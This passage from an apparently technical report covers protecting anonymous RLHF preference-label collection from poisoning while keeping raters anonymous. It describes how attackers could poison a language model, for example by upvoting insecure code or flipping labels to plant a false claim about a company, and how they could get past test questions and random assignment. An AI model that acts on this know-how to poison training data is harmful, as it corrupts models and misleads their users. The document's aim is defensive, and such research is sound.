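Charging by effort protects the experts' program comparisons but lets attackers supply most of the thumbs. Five hours of credit is enough for five comparisons or 18,000 thumbs, which is more than any honest user would click. Cutting the balance to 3,600 credits would limit each expert to one comparison a day, and attackers could still supply 73% of the thumbs.

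Effort is a poor basis for setting the charge for a label, because it measures the work an honest rater does, which an attacker can avoid. An attacker can have a language model compare the programs in seconds, or run a script that always prefers the one with the security flaw without reading either. Charging by effort adds very little against attackers who do the work by hand, because their time is already limited. Effort is still the right basis for paying raters and for checking that the balance covers an honest day's work.

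Pricing tasks by influence gives attackers no advantage in choosing one task over the other, because a full balance buys the same share of either. But the price shouldn't rise without limit when experts are scarce. If only 10 experts took part and gave 50 labels a day between them, the formula would raise the price of a comparison to 80 credits, and each credential could buy only one. The attackers would then supply 3 of 13 labels instead of 15 of 65. Both shares are 23%, the lowest possible with three attackers and 10 honest raters, so the higher price would lose 40 of the 50 honest labels without reducing the attackers' share. The collector would do better to find more experts.

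It could also keep everyone else out of the task. Schlesinger (2026), in *ACT Update*, proposes adding a hidden access level to each token, which would limit how much its owner can spend at once. The limit is α × level + β, so if α is 19 and β is 1, an ordinary rater at level 0 can spend one credit at a time and an expert at level 1 can spend 20. Ordinary raters then couldn't spend enough at once to submit a program comparison, while the experts' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would stay mixed in with everyone else's. The same proposal could let a token carry a second counter, such as the number of comparisons left that day, so that a rater has separate quotas as well as a balance. However, dividing raters into levels makes a small group of experts easier to recognise.

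Each task must have the same price for every rater. Schlesinger and colleagues require this of Budget Privacy Pass because a personal price would single out the person who paid it. The collector therefore can't charge more to a rater it suspects, or set the price after seeing her answer.

It can charge by subject, and probably should for code. The attackers in the example can influence how a model writes programs without comparing any, by asking a chatbot for code and clicking thumbs up when the answer has a security flaw. Hillel and colleagues used 200 bad labels of this kind to make a small model write insecure code in 60% of its programs. Three attackers limited to five program comparisons each per day would take two weeks to send 200 labels, but at one credit per thumbs-up they could send them in a day. A thumbs-up on a coding answer should cost more credits than one on a recipe, even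 though both take a second.

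## Bad labels that stay within the quota

Quotas and prices limit how many bad labels an attacker can send, but the collector still accepts every label within the limit, honest or not. In ordinary crowd work, collectors usually work out which raters are unreliable and discount everything they submit. Anonymous credentials rule this out, because they hide which labels came from the same rater.

### What unlinkability takes away

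Raters' reliability can be measured without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rate from medical records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The crowdsourcing company Toloka includes the method in its software and describes it as two alternating steps. The first estimates the true answer to each task from the workers' responses and their error rates. The second compares each worker's responses with those estimates and updates the error rates. The steps repeat until the estimates stabilize.

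Weighting votes by each rater's accuracy can give a sharply different result from a plain vote. If raters make independent mistakes, one who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. Her vote multiplies the odds on her answer by 9, while five votes against her multiply the odds on the other answer by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. But a collector of unlinkable labels can't calculate anyone's error rate, because each label might be the only one its rater gave.

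Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that links between each rater's ratings can help even when most raters are hostile and working together. The collector assigns items at random and puts the ratings in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, so their rows form one large group. If 30% of the raters are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The collector then rates a few items itself to find out which group to trust. This step is necessary when reliable raters are a minority, because hostile raters could copy the reliable raters' pattern of ratings exactly but shuffle which items get which ratings.

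The number of ratings needed from each rater doesn't grow with the size of the crowd, but it can be enormous. It is proportional to:

1 ÷ (β × α³ × ε⁴)

Here α is the share of raters who are reliable, β is the share of items the collector wants to keep, and ε is the loss of quality it will accept, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α and β are both a half and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 160,000 labels per rater, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A rater with a quota of 20 labels a day would need about 22 years to give 160,000. Steinhardt and colleagues think the true requirement is probably lower. Even so, the proof is more useful as evidence of how much information links contain than as a method for collectors to use.

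Attackers can also exploit reliability estimates. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied methods that give more weight to workers who usually agree with the rest. They calculated which answers from malicious workers would do the most damage, and found that a crowd with 10% malicious workers could produce much larger errors. So a collector that keeps its raters anonymous gives up a useful but incomplete defence.

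It also gives up simpler tools. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a draft for identifying well-behaved web bots without naming them, says its design can't support, among other things, lists of banned bots or audits of what a particular bot has done, and that patterns of misuse become harder to detect. Websites can still fall back on internet addresses, but a label collector can't if its raters use Tor.

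### Test questions

A test question is a comparison whose answer the collector already knows, such as a correct sum against an incorrect one. The collector hides it among real comparisons to check the rater's work. In ordinary crowd work, someone who fails too many tests loses the job, and the company throws out their other answers. When labels are unlinkable, the collector can't tell which other answers came from the same rater, so it can throw out only the failed test answer, which it didn't need.

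The collector can still use the combined test results to estimate how many answers are random. Suppose honest raters get 10% of the tests wrong and people who click at random get 50% wrong. If raters as a whole get 14% wrong, about a tenth of the answers are probably random. The collector can then look for the cause, but it can't remove the random answers.

A compromise is to link a few labels at a time. The rater's software could send her 20 labels for the day as one message with one tag. The tag would act as a pseudonym for that batch, and the next day's batch would get a new one. If four of the 20 comparisons are tests, the collector can reject the whole batch when she gets too many of the tests wrong. The table shows how often that would happen, assuming mistakes are independent.

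| Errors needed to reject a batch | Random rater | Honest rater, wrong 10% of the time | Honest rater, wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 94% | 34% | 76% |
| 2 or more | 69% | 5% | 35% |
| 3 or more | 31% | 0.4% | 8% |

Rejecting batches with two or more errors is a reasonable choice. If a tenth of the batches are random, the rule reduces their share of accepted batches to 3.5% and rejects one in 20 batches from a typical honest rater. Doubling the number of tests to eight and rejecting batches with three or more errors would screen out 86% of random batches and 4% of honest ones, but it would leave only 12 useful labels in each batch. Either way, the collector sees up to 20 of a rater's opinions together, which weakens her anonymity.

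The last column shows another drawback of the rule. A rater may be "wrong" 30% of the time because she is careless, or because the collector has included matters of taste in the answer key. In the second case, the rule removes a third of her batches for disagreeing with the developer. Steinhardt and colleagues similarly object that test questions don't suit work where several answers are equally good. The tests should therefore cover only plain errors, but this also makes them easier for an attacker to recognise and pass.

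Test questions work best against random clicking, which did the least harm in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. Someone who wants a model to make a false claim about one company can answer all unrelated questions honestly, pass all four tests and use one or two labels a day for the attack. The collector could include tests about that company, but it would have to guess the target. If the collector reuses a small set of tests, an attacker with several credentials can also identify them by comparing batches and seeing which questions repeat.

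Tests are even harder to use on thumbs-up votes in ordinary chats, because the user writes the prompts. The attacker that Hillel and colleagues describe would face a test only if the chatbot deliberately gave users some bad answers.

### Asking several raters the same question

The collector can show each comparison to several raters and accept the majority verdict instead of testing them. This doesn't require linking one comparison to another. The table shows how often bad raters outvote honest ones if the collector assigns raters at random and honest raters never make mistakes.

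| Raters per comparison | 10% of labels are bad | 30% of labels are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 10% |

In the earlier example, 1,000 honest raters give five labels each a day, and an attacker with 28 credentials can add 560 bad ones, about 10% of the total. If the collector uses each label separately, all 560 go into training. With five raters per comparison, the same labels cover 1,112 comparisons, and the attacker wins about ten of them. That reduction is a large improvement even if the harm depends on the number of bad labels rather than their share.

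Taking the majority of five labels leaves the collector with a fifth as many comparisons to train on. It also protects less well when honest raters make mistakes. If they choose the worse answer 10% of the time, the majority is wrong in about 5% of comparisons. A vote also hides disagreement, since a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous result. The collector could keep all five labels, but then it would be training on the bad ones again.

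The system must assign comparisons to raters at random. If raters can choose what to judge, an attacker needs only three credentials to win any comparison that five people judge. Three credentials cost a total of 78 cents at the US price for phone verification. If each allows 20 labels a day, the attacker could win 20 comparisons a day with the same three. Limiting each credential to one label per comparison doesn't prevent this, because the attacker uses each credential only once per comparison.

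If raters can decline a comparison without using up a slot, an attacker can get around random assignment by reloading the page until the right comparison appears. The collector can prevent this by using up a slot when it hands out a comparison, whether or not a label comes back. The rater's software would send the tag and proof first, and the collector would store the comparison's number beside the tag and accept a label only for that comparison. To have an even chance of winning a particular comparison, an attacker would then have to supply half of all the labels, which takes 250 credentials in the example instead of three. An honest rater would lose a slot whenever she skipped a comparison she knew nothing about, so she might need a slightly larger quota.

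A more elaborate voting rule wouldn't necessarily help. Fang and colleagues propose, among other defences, splitting the workers who judged an item into groups, averaging each group's answers, and taking the median of the averages. This suits numerical ratings, where a few extreme values can distort an average. With only two possible answers, it becomes a majority vote among groups, which can be easier to rig than a plain majority vote. If nine raters form three groups of three, four attackers can win if two are in one group and two in another, while a plain majority would take five.

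Repeated rating works best for comparisons that the collector chooses and can show to anyone. It usually doesn't suit a user's own conversation, because the collector would have to show a private chat to four strangers.

### Training that tolerates bad labels

The collector could also accept some bad labels and change the training so that they do less damage. Yang and colleagues, whose measurements of label-flipping attacks appear earlier in this report, designed two such methods for DPO. Both reduce the influence of the labels that would do the most damage if they were bad, without trying to identify which labels are bad.

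Both use the simplified model from the earlier discussion of flipped labels, in which reversing a label changes the training signal by a fixed amount. The size of the change depends on the features of the two answers:

score = β × length of (features of one answer − features of the other)

Here β is again the DPO setting, not the share of items in the formula above. The score is low when the two answers are nearly identical and high when they are very different. It is the same whichever answer the rater preferred, so the collector can calculate it before training and an attacker can't change it by reversing the label.

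Trim-K removes the K labels with the highest scores, where K is the largest number of bad labels the collector expects. Soft-Trim-K keeps those labels but gives them less weight, with the largest reductions for the highest-scoring labels. A quota helps to set K. If the collector expects up to 20 attacking credentials and allows each one 5 labels a day, K is 100 for a day's data.

For Trim-K, Yang and colleagues prove that an attacker who reverses up to K of N labels can shift the average training signal away from its honest value by at most:

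bias + K × δ ÷ (N − K)

The bias is the change caused by removing K labels, even if nobody attacks, and δ is the highest score among the labels that remain. For example, suppose there are ten labels, the highest scores are 9, 8 and 3, and K is 2. Without a defence, reversing the top two labels could shift the average by up to (9 + 8) ÷ 10 = 1.7. After trimming, two reversed labels can shift it by at most 2 × 3 ÷ 8 = 0.75. But removing the top two labels could itself shift the average by as much as 2.3. Trimming gives a better guarantee than doing nothing only if the removed labels would have affected the model in much the same way as the rest. In this example, the bias must be below 0.95.

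The guarantee also fails if there are more than K bad labels, and it covers only the simplified model, not full language models.

Yang and colleagues compared their methods with four older ones on 160,000 comparisons, 48,000 of which had reversed labels. The table shows how far each trained model's choices were from those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the correct labels, so lower numbers are better. The "penalty" discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

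| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Flips chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
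| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

No method was best against all three attacks. rDPO corrects for a known rate of random mistakes, and it did so very well. Against the targeted attack, which breaks that assumption, it ended up nearly four times as far from the honest model as ordinary DPO. Dr. DPO gives less weight to labels that the model predicts are unlikely, so once a model has started to learn from bad labels, Dr. DPO can give less weight to the honest ones.

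Trim-K defeated the attack on the highest-scoring labels because it removed every reversed label. Against the targeted attack, it was worse than no defence. It removed only 42% of the reversed labels, so most of the labels it removed were honest. Adding the penalty helped a great deal, but the penalty without Trim-K gave most of that improvement. WDPO and KLDPO, designed for data that changes between training and use, came closest to the honest model under the targeted attack, but their distances from it were 0.096 and 0.089 even without an attack.

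A collector with a working quota should care most about smaller attacks. In tests on three datasets with 5% of the labels reversed, every method with the penalty ended up further from the honest model than ordinary DPO. On one dataset the distance was 0.030, compared with 0.015 for ordinary DPO. With 10% reversed, the penalty made little difference on that dataset and did harm on the other two. It clearly helped only when 20% or 30% were reversed. Adding these defences would probably do more harm than good for a collector that has kept the poison share to 2%.

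The results might differ for a real chat model. The only test of a more flexible model used a tiny network with eight hidden units. In that test, with 30% of labels reversed, Trim-K with the penalty came 19% closer to the honest model than the penalty alone did.

### Reputation without a name

Removing bad labels doesn't stop the same rater from sending more the next day. To stop the rater, the collector needs a way to penalise a credential it can't identify.

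A hidden balance can do this when the collector can spot the problem immediately. In Mozilla's PACT design, a site can raise or lower the balance each time a visitor presents a credential. A collector could use this to deduct 20 of a rater's 100 daily credits whenever she fails a test question. She could then submit fewer labels, but they would stay unlinkable. In the related architecture that Schlesinger and colleagues describe, the site learns only whether the hidden state meets a condition, such as being above a minimum. The site can also refuse to accept the same endorsement twice, so that a visitor with a bad record can't use it to get a fresh credential. An attacker could tell from the penalty which question was a test, so the collector would have to retire that question.

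Often the collector discovers a bad label much later, perhaps after training a model and noticing that it repeats a false claim. By then the rater has left, and she has no reason to come back and collect a penalty. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, solve this by making her check for penalties before she can act again. They built and timed a prototype for anonymous discussion sites. For a rater, it would work like this:

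1. When she sends a label, her software creates a random number called a ticket. It gives the ticket to the collector and adds it to a list in her credential.
2. If the collector later decides that the label was bad, it posts the ticket on a public board with an encrypted penalty, such as a loss of 3 points.
3. Her software looks up every ticket on its list and applies any penalties to her hidden score. A zero-knowledge proof shows that it hasn't skipped any.
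4. Before her next label, she proves that her score is high enough and that she has checked the whole list recently, for example in the past 24 hours.

The collector never learns whose score went down. A rater whose score is too low can't produce the proof, so her next label fails. The tickets also work as signature keys, so only the collector can post a penalty for one of its labels.

The penalty applies to the rater's credential but doesn't affect the other labels she has sent. If the collector finds one poisoned label in March, it can lower her score, but it doesn't learn which of February's labels were hers. It would have to find every other bad label separately, for example by searching the text for the false claim.

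Tickets can't stay open forever, because the rater's software has to check them all. Shih and colleagues suggest closing them after 24 hours on Wikipedia, where editors make 90% of their reversals within five hours. Labels may need much longer. With 20 labels a day and tickets that last 30 days, each rater would have 600 open tickets. The prototype took roughly a third of a second per ticket on a desktop computer when checking many at once, so a full check would take about three and a half minutes. Using one ticket for a whole day's batch would reduce that to ten seconds. The collector needs only 2.8 milliseconds to verify a proof.

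Long-lived tickets also endanger raters. Until a ticket closes, the rater's device holds a record that lets anyone who seizes the device connect her to the label. Shih and colleagues say this may make such systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses. A rater who judges answers about her own government would be safer with tickets that close after a day, although the collector would then miss most problems that are discovered only after training.

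BLAC, a scheme from 2010, uses a public list of bad posts, much like EPID's list of unwanted signatures. Rosenberg, Maller and Miers (2021) note in *SNARKBlock* that in earlier versions, the server's work for each user increases as the list grows. PEREA, another early design, checks only each user's most recent actions, up to a fixed number. That would suit a quota well, because if credentials last three days and allow 20 labels a day, no user can have more than 60 labels to check. But these lists mostly just ban people, while a score allows a lesser penalty for an honest mistake.

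Like EPID's list, a score lets the collector punish raters who disagree with it, and raters would soon learn to agree. A sensible rule would allow penalties only for clear failures, such as choosing a wrong sum over a correct one, and would require the collector to publish the reason for each penalty. That would protect honest raters, but it would also protect a targeted attacker who passes the tests.

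### The cost of distrusting newcomers

Penalties do little to deter an attacker who can buy another credential for 26 cents. Reputation matters only if new credentials have less influence than established ones. The prototype from Shih and colleagues allows newcomers one post a day and users with a good reputation ten. If a collector applied the same limits to labels, an attacker with 20 new credentials could send 20 labels on the first day instead of 200.

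*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes the Influence Limiter, a method for protecting a system that predicts which items a person will like. When the person later rates an item, the system checks whether each earlier rating made the prediction better or worse. The harm a rater can do with the next rating is limited to the total good they have done so far, plus a small starting allowance of c ÷ n. An attacker with n false identities can therefore do at most c units of damage overall.

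For example, if c is 1 and n is 100, each newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.01. A rater whose first rating improves a prediction by 0.02 can affect the next one by up to 0.03. Honest newcomers face the same limit, so the system ignores some of what they know. Resnick and Sami prove that this loss per honest rater grows in proportion to the logarithm of n ÷ c, and that no method can do fundamentally better, because it takes many ratings to tell a knowledgeable person from someone guessing at random. With c at 1, preparing for 10,000 false identities instead of 100 roughly doubles the loss. If an attacker can create unlimited identities, a safe system has to ignore everybody, so reputation can't replace checks at enrolment.

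The loss would fall mainly on occasional volunteers. Most visitors to Arena, for example, would leave before they had earned much influence. The remaining influence would go to the most active raters, whose dominance a low quota is supposed to reduce. A company with regular paid raters would lose much less.

The method also needs a later verdict to judge each rating against. Preference labels rarely get one, though the collector could have trusted staff check a sample and send the results back through tickets. Nobody seems to have tried this with preference labels. Because the limit applies to net damage, an attacker could gain influence with hundreds of honest labels about recipes and then use it to promote a false claim about one company. Keeping a separate score for each subject would make that harder, but every rater would start as a newcomer in each new subject.

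## Whether raters stay anonymous in practice

Although the cryptography hides which credential signed a label, a collector may be able to identify the rater from what the label contains, when it arrived or who got paid for it. Catarineu and colleagues leave much of this problem outside their design and assume that a safe anonymous network already exists.

### Written reasons and prompts

Some collectors ask raters to explain their choices, and a thumbs-up in a chatbot usually comes with the user's prompts. Language models have quickly become better at identifying who wrote such text. In 2025, two studies (Adewumi and colleagues; Hicke and Mimno) found that models could identify famous authors but struggled with less popular ones. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written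 for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers' names had never been published alongside their reviews, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Given a single review and no web access, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author 55% of the time.

An issuer could identify raters more accurately because it has a list of everyone who enrolled. When the researchers added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports a similar test with only a few candidate authors, where models picked the right author 42% of the time and human researchers did so 11% of the time.

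Most raters are harder to name than conference reviewers, who publish a great deal under their own names. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified the account behind 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who hadn't posted there. It also did worse on short texts, naming the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. So a rater who has never published anything and gives a one-line reason is fairly safe from this attack. But when the model reported a confidence of 25% or more, it was correct 87% of the time, so a hostile collector could ignore the less confident guesses and act on the rest.

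A collector might also group raters' reasons by style without identifying anyone. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) treats the way an annotator explains choices as a stable habit that a model can learn, and warns that this habit may reflect sensitive personal traits. Nobody seems to have tried grouping unlinkable preference labels this way.

Facts in the text can identify a rater too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, with direct identifiers removed. By searching the web, it correctly named 226 of them (67%), for $1 to $4 each, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The summaries drew on each person's whole posting history, which a collector of unlinkable labels wouldn't have. But the agent apparently also identified nine of 33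 scientists, each from a single partly redacted interview that Anthropic had published. A thumbs-up stored with a long conversation about the user's work carries much the same risk.

The safest remedy is to accept only clicks on comparisons that the collector wrote. A short menu of reasons, such as "wrong fact" or "too long", would keep some of the information that written reasons provide. If the collector needs free text, a language model could rewrite it on the rater's own device, so that nobody else sees the original. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of 398 private reviews, the share that two other tests could attribute fell from about 41% to 15%. On Reddit comments, the best result fell only from 17% to 10%. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) proposes an agent that estimates how recognisable a text is and guides the writer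 towards safer wording. Rewording can't protect a rater whose reason includes an identifying fact, such as a mention of the only children's hospital in her town.

### Recognising a rater from her clicks

Clicks without text can also identify someone if enough of them are linked. In 2006, Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) showed in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* how to find one person's record from a few known ratings. Their program scores how well each record matches those ratings, giving extra weight to films that few people rated. It accepts the highest-scoring record only if that score is well above the second highest.

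| What the attacker knows about a subscriber | Records it singles out |
|---|---|
| Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates to within 14 days | 99% |
| Two ratings and dates to within three days | 68% |
| Eight ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, two of them possibly wrong, and no dates | 84% |

Once the attacker had found the record, they could read everything else the subscriber had rated. Unlinkability helps most against this kind of attack, because if every label is a separate record, someone who recognises one of a rater's clicks learns nothing about the others.

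Batch pseudonyms, which link a day's labels so that the collector can check their quality, bring the problem back. Suppose 1,000 raters each judge the same 20 comparisons, and their answers to each comparison are split evenly and independently of the others. Each of a rater's answers that an attacker knows cuts the number of matching batches by about half, so 13 known answers would usually leave only hers. The attacker might get those answers from screenshots she had posted, and could then read her other seven. Doubling the number of raters would add little protection, because the attacker would need only one more answer. The attacker would need fewer answers if raters judged different comparisons.

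The collector can reduce the risk by keeping batches small and deleting arrival times before it stores the labels. But raters have to trust it to do so, since it sees when the labels arrive.

### Slots and tags

The slot numbers visible in DAA are harmless in a large crowd, but in a small one they help the collector work out which labels came from the same rater, because two labels with the same basename but different tags must come from different raters. Suppose only two raters are active one day and each sends 20 labels. Without slot numbers, there are about 69 billion ways to split the 40 labels into two sets of 20. With them, the collector knows that each slot contains one label from each rater, which leaves 524,288 ways. If the collector recognises a rater's writing in one label from slot 6, it also knows who sent the other label in that slot.

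Schemes with hidden counters remove this clue, but they can't hide how many people judged a comparison if each credential may judge it only once. Suppose only five raters are qualified for a medical task and the collector receives five different tags for one comparison. All five must have answered, so if they all preferred the same answer, the collector knows how each of them voted, even though it can't match any tag to a name. Asking only three of the five would leave some doubt, as long as the collector didn't know which three.

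### Issuers that shrink the crowd

A dishonest issuer can deliberately shrink the crowd that a rater hides in. Catarineu and colleagues describe two ways to do this when the issuer and the collector work together.

One way an issuer could narrow down who sent a label is to give different raters different public keys. A label that passes the check under a key held by three people must have come from one of those three. In the Cliqz design, each user's software downloads the keys anonymously, so the issuer can't choose who gets which. The software also downloads them again from time to time, and can stop sending data if a key changes before its announced expiry date. This works only while the downloads are anonymous, because an issuer that could recognise a rater's connection could give her the same special key every time.

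A public log gives better protection. Talwar and colleagues suggest publishing the keys and settings for each collection in a log that anyone can inspect, so that every device sees the same ones. Akama and colleagues assume that users have checked the keys on a trusted public board. Most raters will rely on their software or on outside experts to do this checking.

In the other attack, the collector refuses credentials to everyone except the target, so every label must be hers. Catarineu and colleagues concede that their design can't prevent this, but argue that the collector would have too much to lose, because it would get no data from anyone else and the people it refused might complain publicly. Their argument is convincing for a browser company with millions of users. But a collector with a panel of five doctors would lose only four people's labels for a morning, and could explain the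 refusals as a server fault.

The issuer could also hide the attack by inventing the other members of the group. Talwar and colleagues consider an attacker who isolates one person's data by keeping other honest people out of a batch and filling it with known data. Rate limits make this hard for an outsider, who needs a real device for every few contributions, but an issuer can create credentials freely. A rater's software can confirm that her own credential is valid under the published key, but not that the other members exist. Independent identity checks at enrolment would help. A separate issuer would also help, though Catarineu and colleagues doubt that two organisations could ever prove they were independent.

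### Fifty raters, then five, then two

Even with an honest issuer, the collector can narrow down who sent a label from how it was sent. The most obvious clue is the rater's internet address. Tor can hide it, as can the similar chain of relays that Talwar and colleagues propose. Message length is another clue, because someone watching the network could tell a long written reason from a click. Cliqz therefore pads every signed message to about 16 kilobytes.

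Timing is harder to hide. Suppose a company has 50 raters, five of whom are cleared to judge medical answers. A label on a question about drug doses arrives at 10:40, and according to sign-in records, only two of the five were working between 10:00 and 11:00. The table gives the chance that a particular one of those two sent it. The last column adds a weak clue from the text, such as a spelling that rater is four times as likely to use as anyone else.

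| What the collector knows | Possible senders | Chance it was her | Chance with the spelling clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label came from one of its raters | 50 | 2% | 8% |
| The sender was cleared for medical tasks | 5 | 20% | 50% |
| The sender was working in that hour | 2 | 50% | 80% |

A random delay of a few minutes before sending wouldn't help here, because the same two people would still be the only candidates. If an independent relay held the labels until the evening and shuffled them, all five might be possible senders again. Holding them for a month wouldn't raise the number above five.

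Talwar and colleagues' servers release nothing until they have received a minimum number of contributions. That works in their system because each device contributes once. In the medical task, though, a batch of 20 labels could come from five people, or even one. The only remedies are to clear more raters for medical work or to tell the existing ones plainly that their anonymity on those questions is weak.

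A rater who submits several labels is easier to identify if the collector can tell that they came from the same person. Suppose each of the 50 raters works in about half of all hours, independently of the others, and six labels from different hours contain the same unusual phrase. On average, fewer than one rater besides the author would have been working in all six hours.

None of these precautions protects a rater whose computer runs monitoring software, which some annotation companies require. The software could record her screen before the label is encrypted.

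### Paying raters without linking their labels

A company that pays for each label normally keeps a record of who sent it. Blind signatures, the technique behind one-use tokens, can separate the payment from the label. Nobody seems to have tried the following arrangement with preference labels:

1. With each label, the rater's software sends the collector a disguised random number.
2. If the collector accepts the label, it signs the disguised number and returns it over the same anonymous connection.
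3. Her software removes the disguise, which leaves a payment token worth, say, 50 cents.
4. At the end of the month, she gives her tokens to a payroll office under her own name. The office checks that they are valid and unused, and pays her.

If she hands in 160 tokens, the office learns that the collector accepted 160 of her labels, but not which ones, even if it compares records with the collector. Each label needs its own token, because reusing one could let others link her labels. Teranishi and colleagues point out that when someone spends the same electronic coin several times, others can link the payments by comparing the coins.

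The totals can still reveal who gave which labels. Suppose medical labels earn special tokens worth $8. If the collector accepted 37 medical labels in March and one doctor hands in 37 of these tokens, every medical label that month was hers. A flat monthly fee for anyone who hands in at least 20 tokens would hide the exact numbers, but raters would have less reason to keep labeling after earning their twentieth. The collector also can't recover the payment for a label that later turns out to be bad, because it doesn't know whom it paid for that label.

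Raters can seldom be anonymous to the payroll office. Tax rules generally require a business to record whom it paid and how much, and employers often have to record working hours too, though the details depend on the country and on whether the rater is an employee or a contractor. Payroll can usually meet these rules with a name, an amount and a timesheet, without knowing which answers the rater preferred. But in the medical example, a record like a timesheet narrowed five possible senders to two. The payroll office should therefore keep timesheets from the collector, and preferably belong to a different company from the collector.

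### Trusting an annotation firm instead

Much of this trouble disappears if raters trust an intermediary. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that paid annotators usually work in managed systems already, often as contractors or crowdworkers. The firm that manages them can enforce a quota by counting each rater's labels, pay people normally, and send the developer each label under a pseudonym, so the developer can still exclude unreliable raters.

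In exchange, the firm can identify who sent each label, and the developer receives long records linked by pseudonym, like the ones Netflix published. The firm could remove the pseudonyms and shuffle the labels before passing them on, but then it would have to do the quality control itself.

| Arrangement | Who can name a label's sender | Who can link one rater's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Developer collects labels and removes the names | Developer, until it removes them | Developer, until it removes them |
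| Firm passes on pseudonyms | Firm | Firm and developer |
| Firm removes pseudonyms and shuffles | Firm | Firm |
| Anonymous credentials, clicks only, large crowd | Nobody, if the network is anonymous | Nobody, if the network is anonymous |
| Anonymous credentials with written reasons | Anyone who recognises the writing | Anyone who recognises the writing |

Akama and colleagues argue that there is no reliable way to guarantee that separate organisations will keep their records apart. Talwar and colleagues are more optimistic. They think that using even two departments of the same company is better than using one department, because no single failure exposes everybody and a breach is easier to detect.

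Anonymous credentials are worth the trouble when raters fear someone who could get hold of the firm's records, and when thousands of raters are clicking on comparisons they didn't write. Volunteers judging answers about their own government fit that description well. If the raters are instead fifty doctors who write a paragraph about every choice, deleting the firm's records quickly would protect them about as well as credentials, with much less trouble.

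### How European law treats the labels

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data but not anonymous data. The most important recent ruling on the difference is *EDPS v SRB* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the EU. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte under pseudonyms, without first telling the commenters that Deloitte would receive them.

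The court decided three points that matter for preference labels. A personal opinion relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking. Pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone, since a recipient may have no way to identify the author. But the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation collecting it can identify them, not on whether the recipient can. The court set aside the earlier judgment, which had favoured the board, and sent the case back to the lower court.

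A preference label is an opinion, so it probably relates to its rater. If an annotation firm keeps a list of raters' names, pseudonymous labels are personal data for that firm. The firm must tell raters where their labels will go, even if the developer could never identify the raters.

Whether the labels are also personal data for the developer depends partly on who decides what they are used for. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which advises on how to apply the GDPR, addresses this in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft was open for comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). It contrasts a retailer that hires an agency to analyse its customer records with a hospital that gives records to an independent research institute. The agency works for the retailer, so the data is personal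 for both if the retailer can identify the customers. The institute sets its own purposes, so the answer depends on whether the institute itself could identify the patients.

A developer that buys a finished dataset resembles the institute. A developer that hires a firm to collect labels on its instructions has a weaker case that the data is anonymous, especially if its contract lets it ask for the raters' names. This is because the guidelines include means of identification available through a third party. Under the guidelines, a person is also identifiable if someone can distinguish them from others and treat them differently. A developer that uses a lasting pseudonym to discount one rater's labels may therefore be handling personal data even if it knows no names.

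With anonymous credentials, the issuer's enrolment list is personal data in any case, but the labels may not be. Under the guidelines, data is safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. Data that fails any of these three tests needs further analysis. A single click stored without a time or text has a good chance of passing, but a thumbs-up attached to a long conversation is much less likely to pass because detailed records are easier to re-identify.

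The law may still change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that national governments had agreed their position on a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the present definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

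If the labels do count as anonymous, the collector can use them more freely, but a rater who changes her mind can't have her labels deleted, because nobody can tell which ones are hers.
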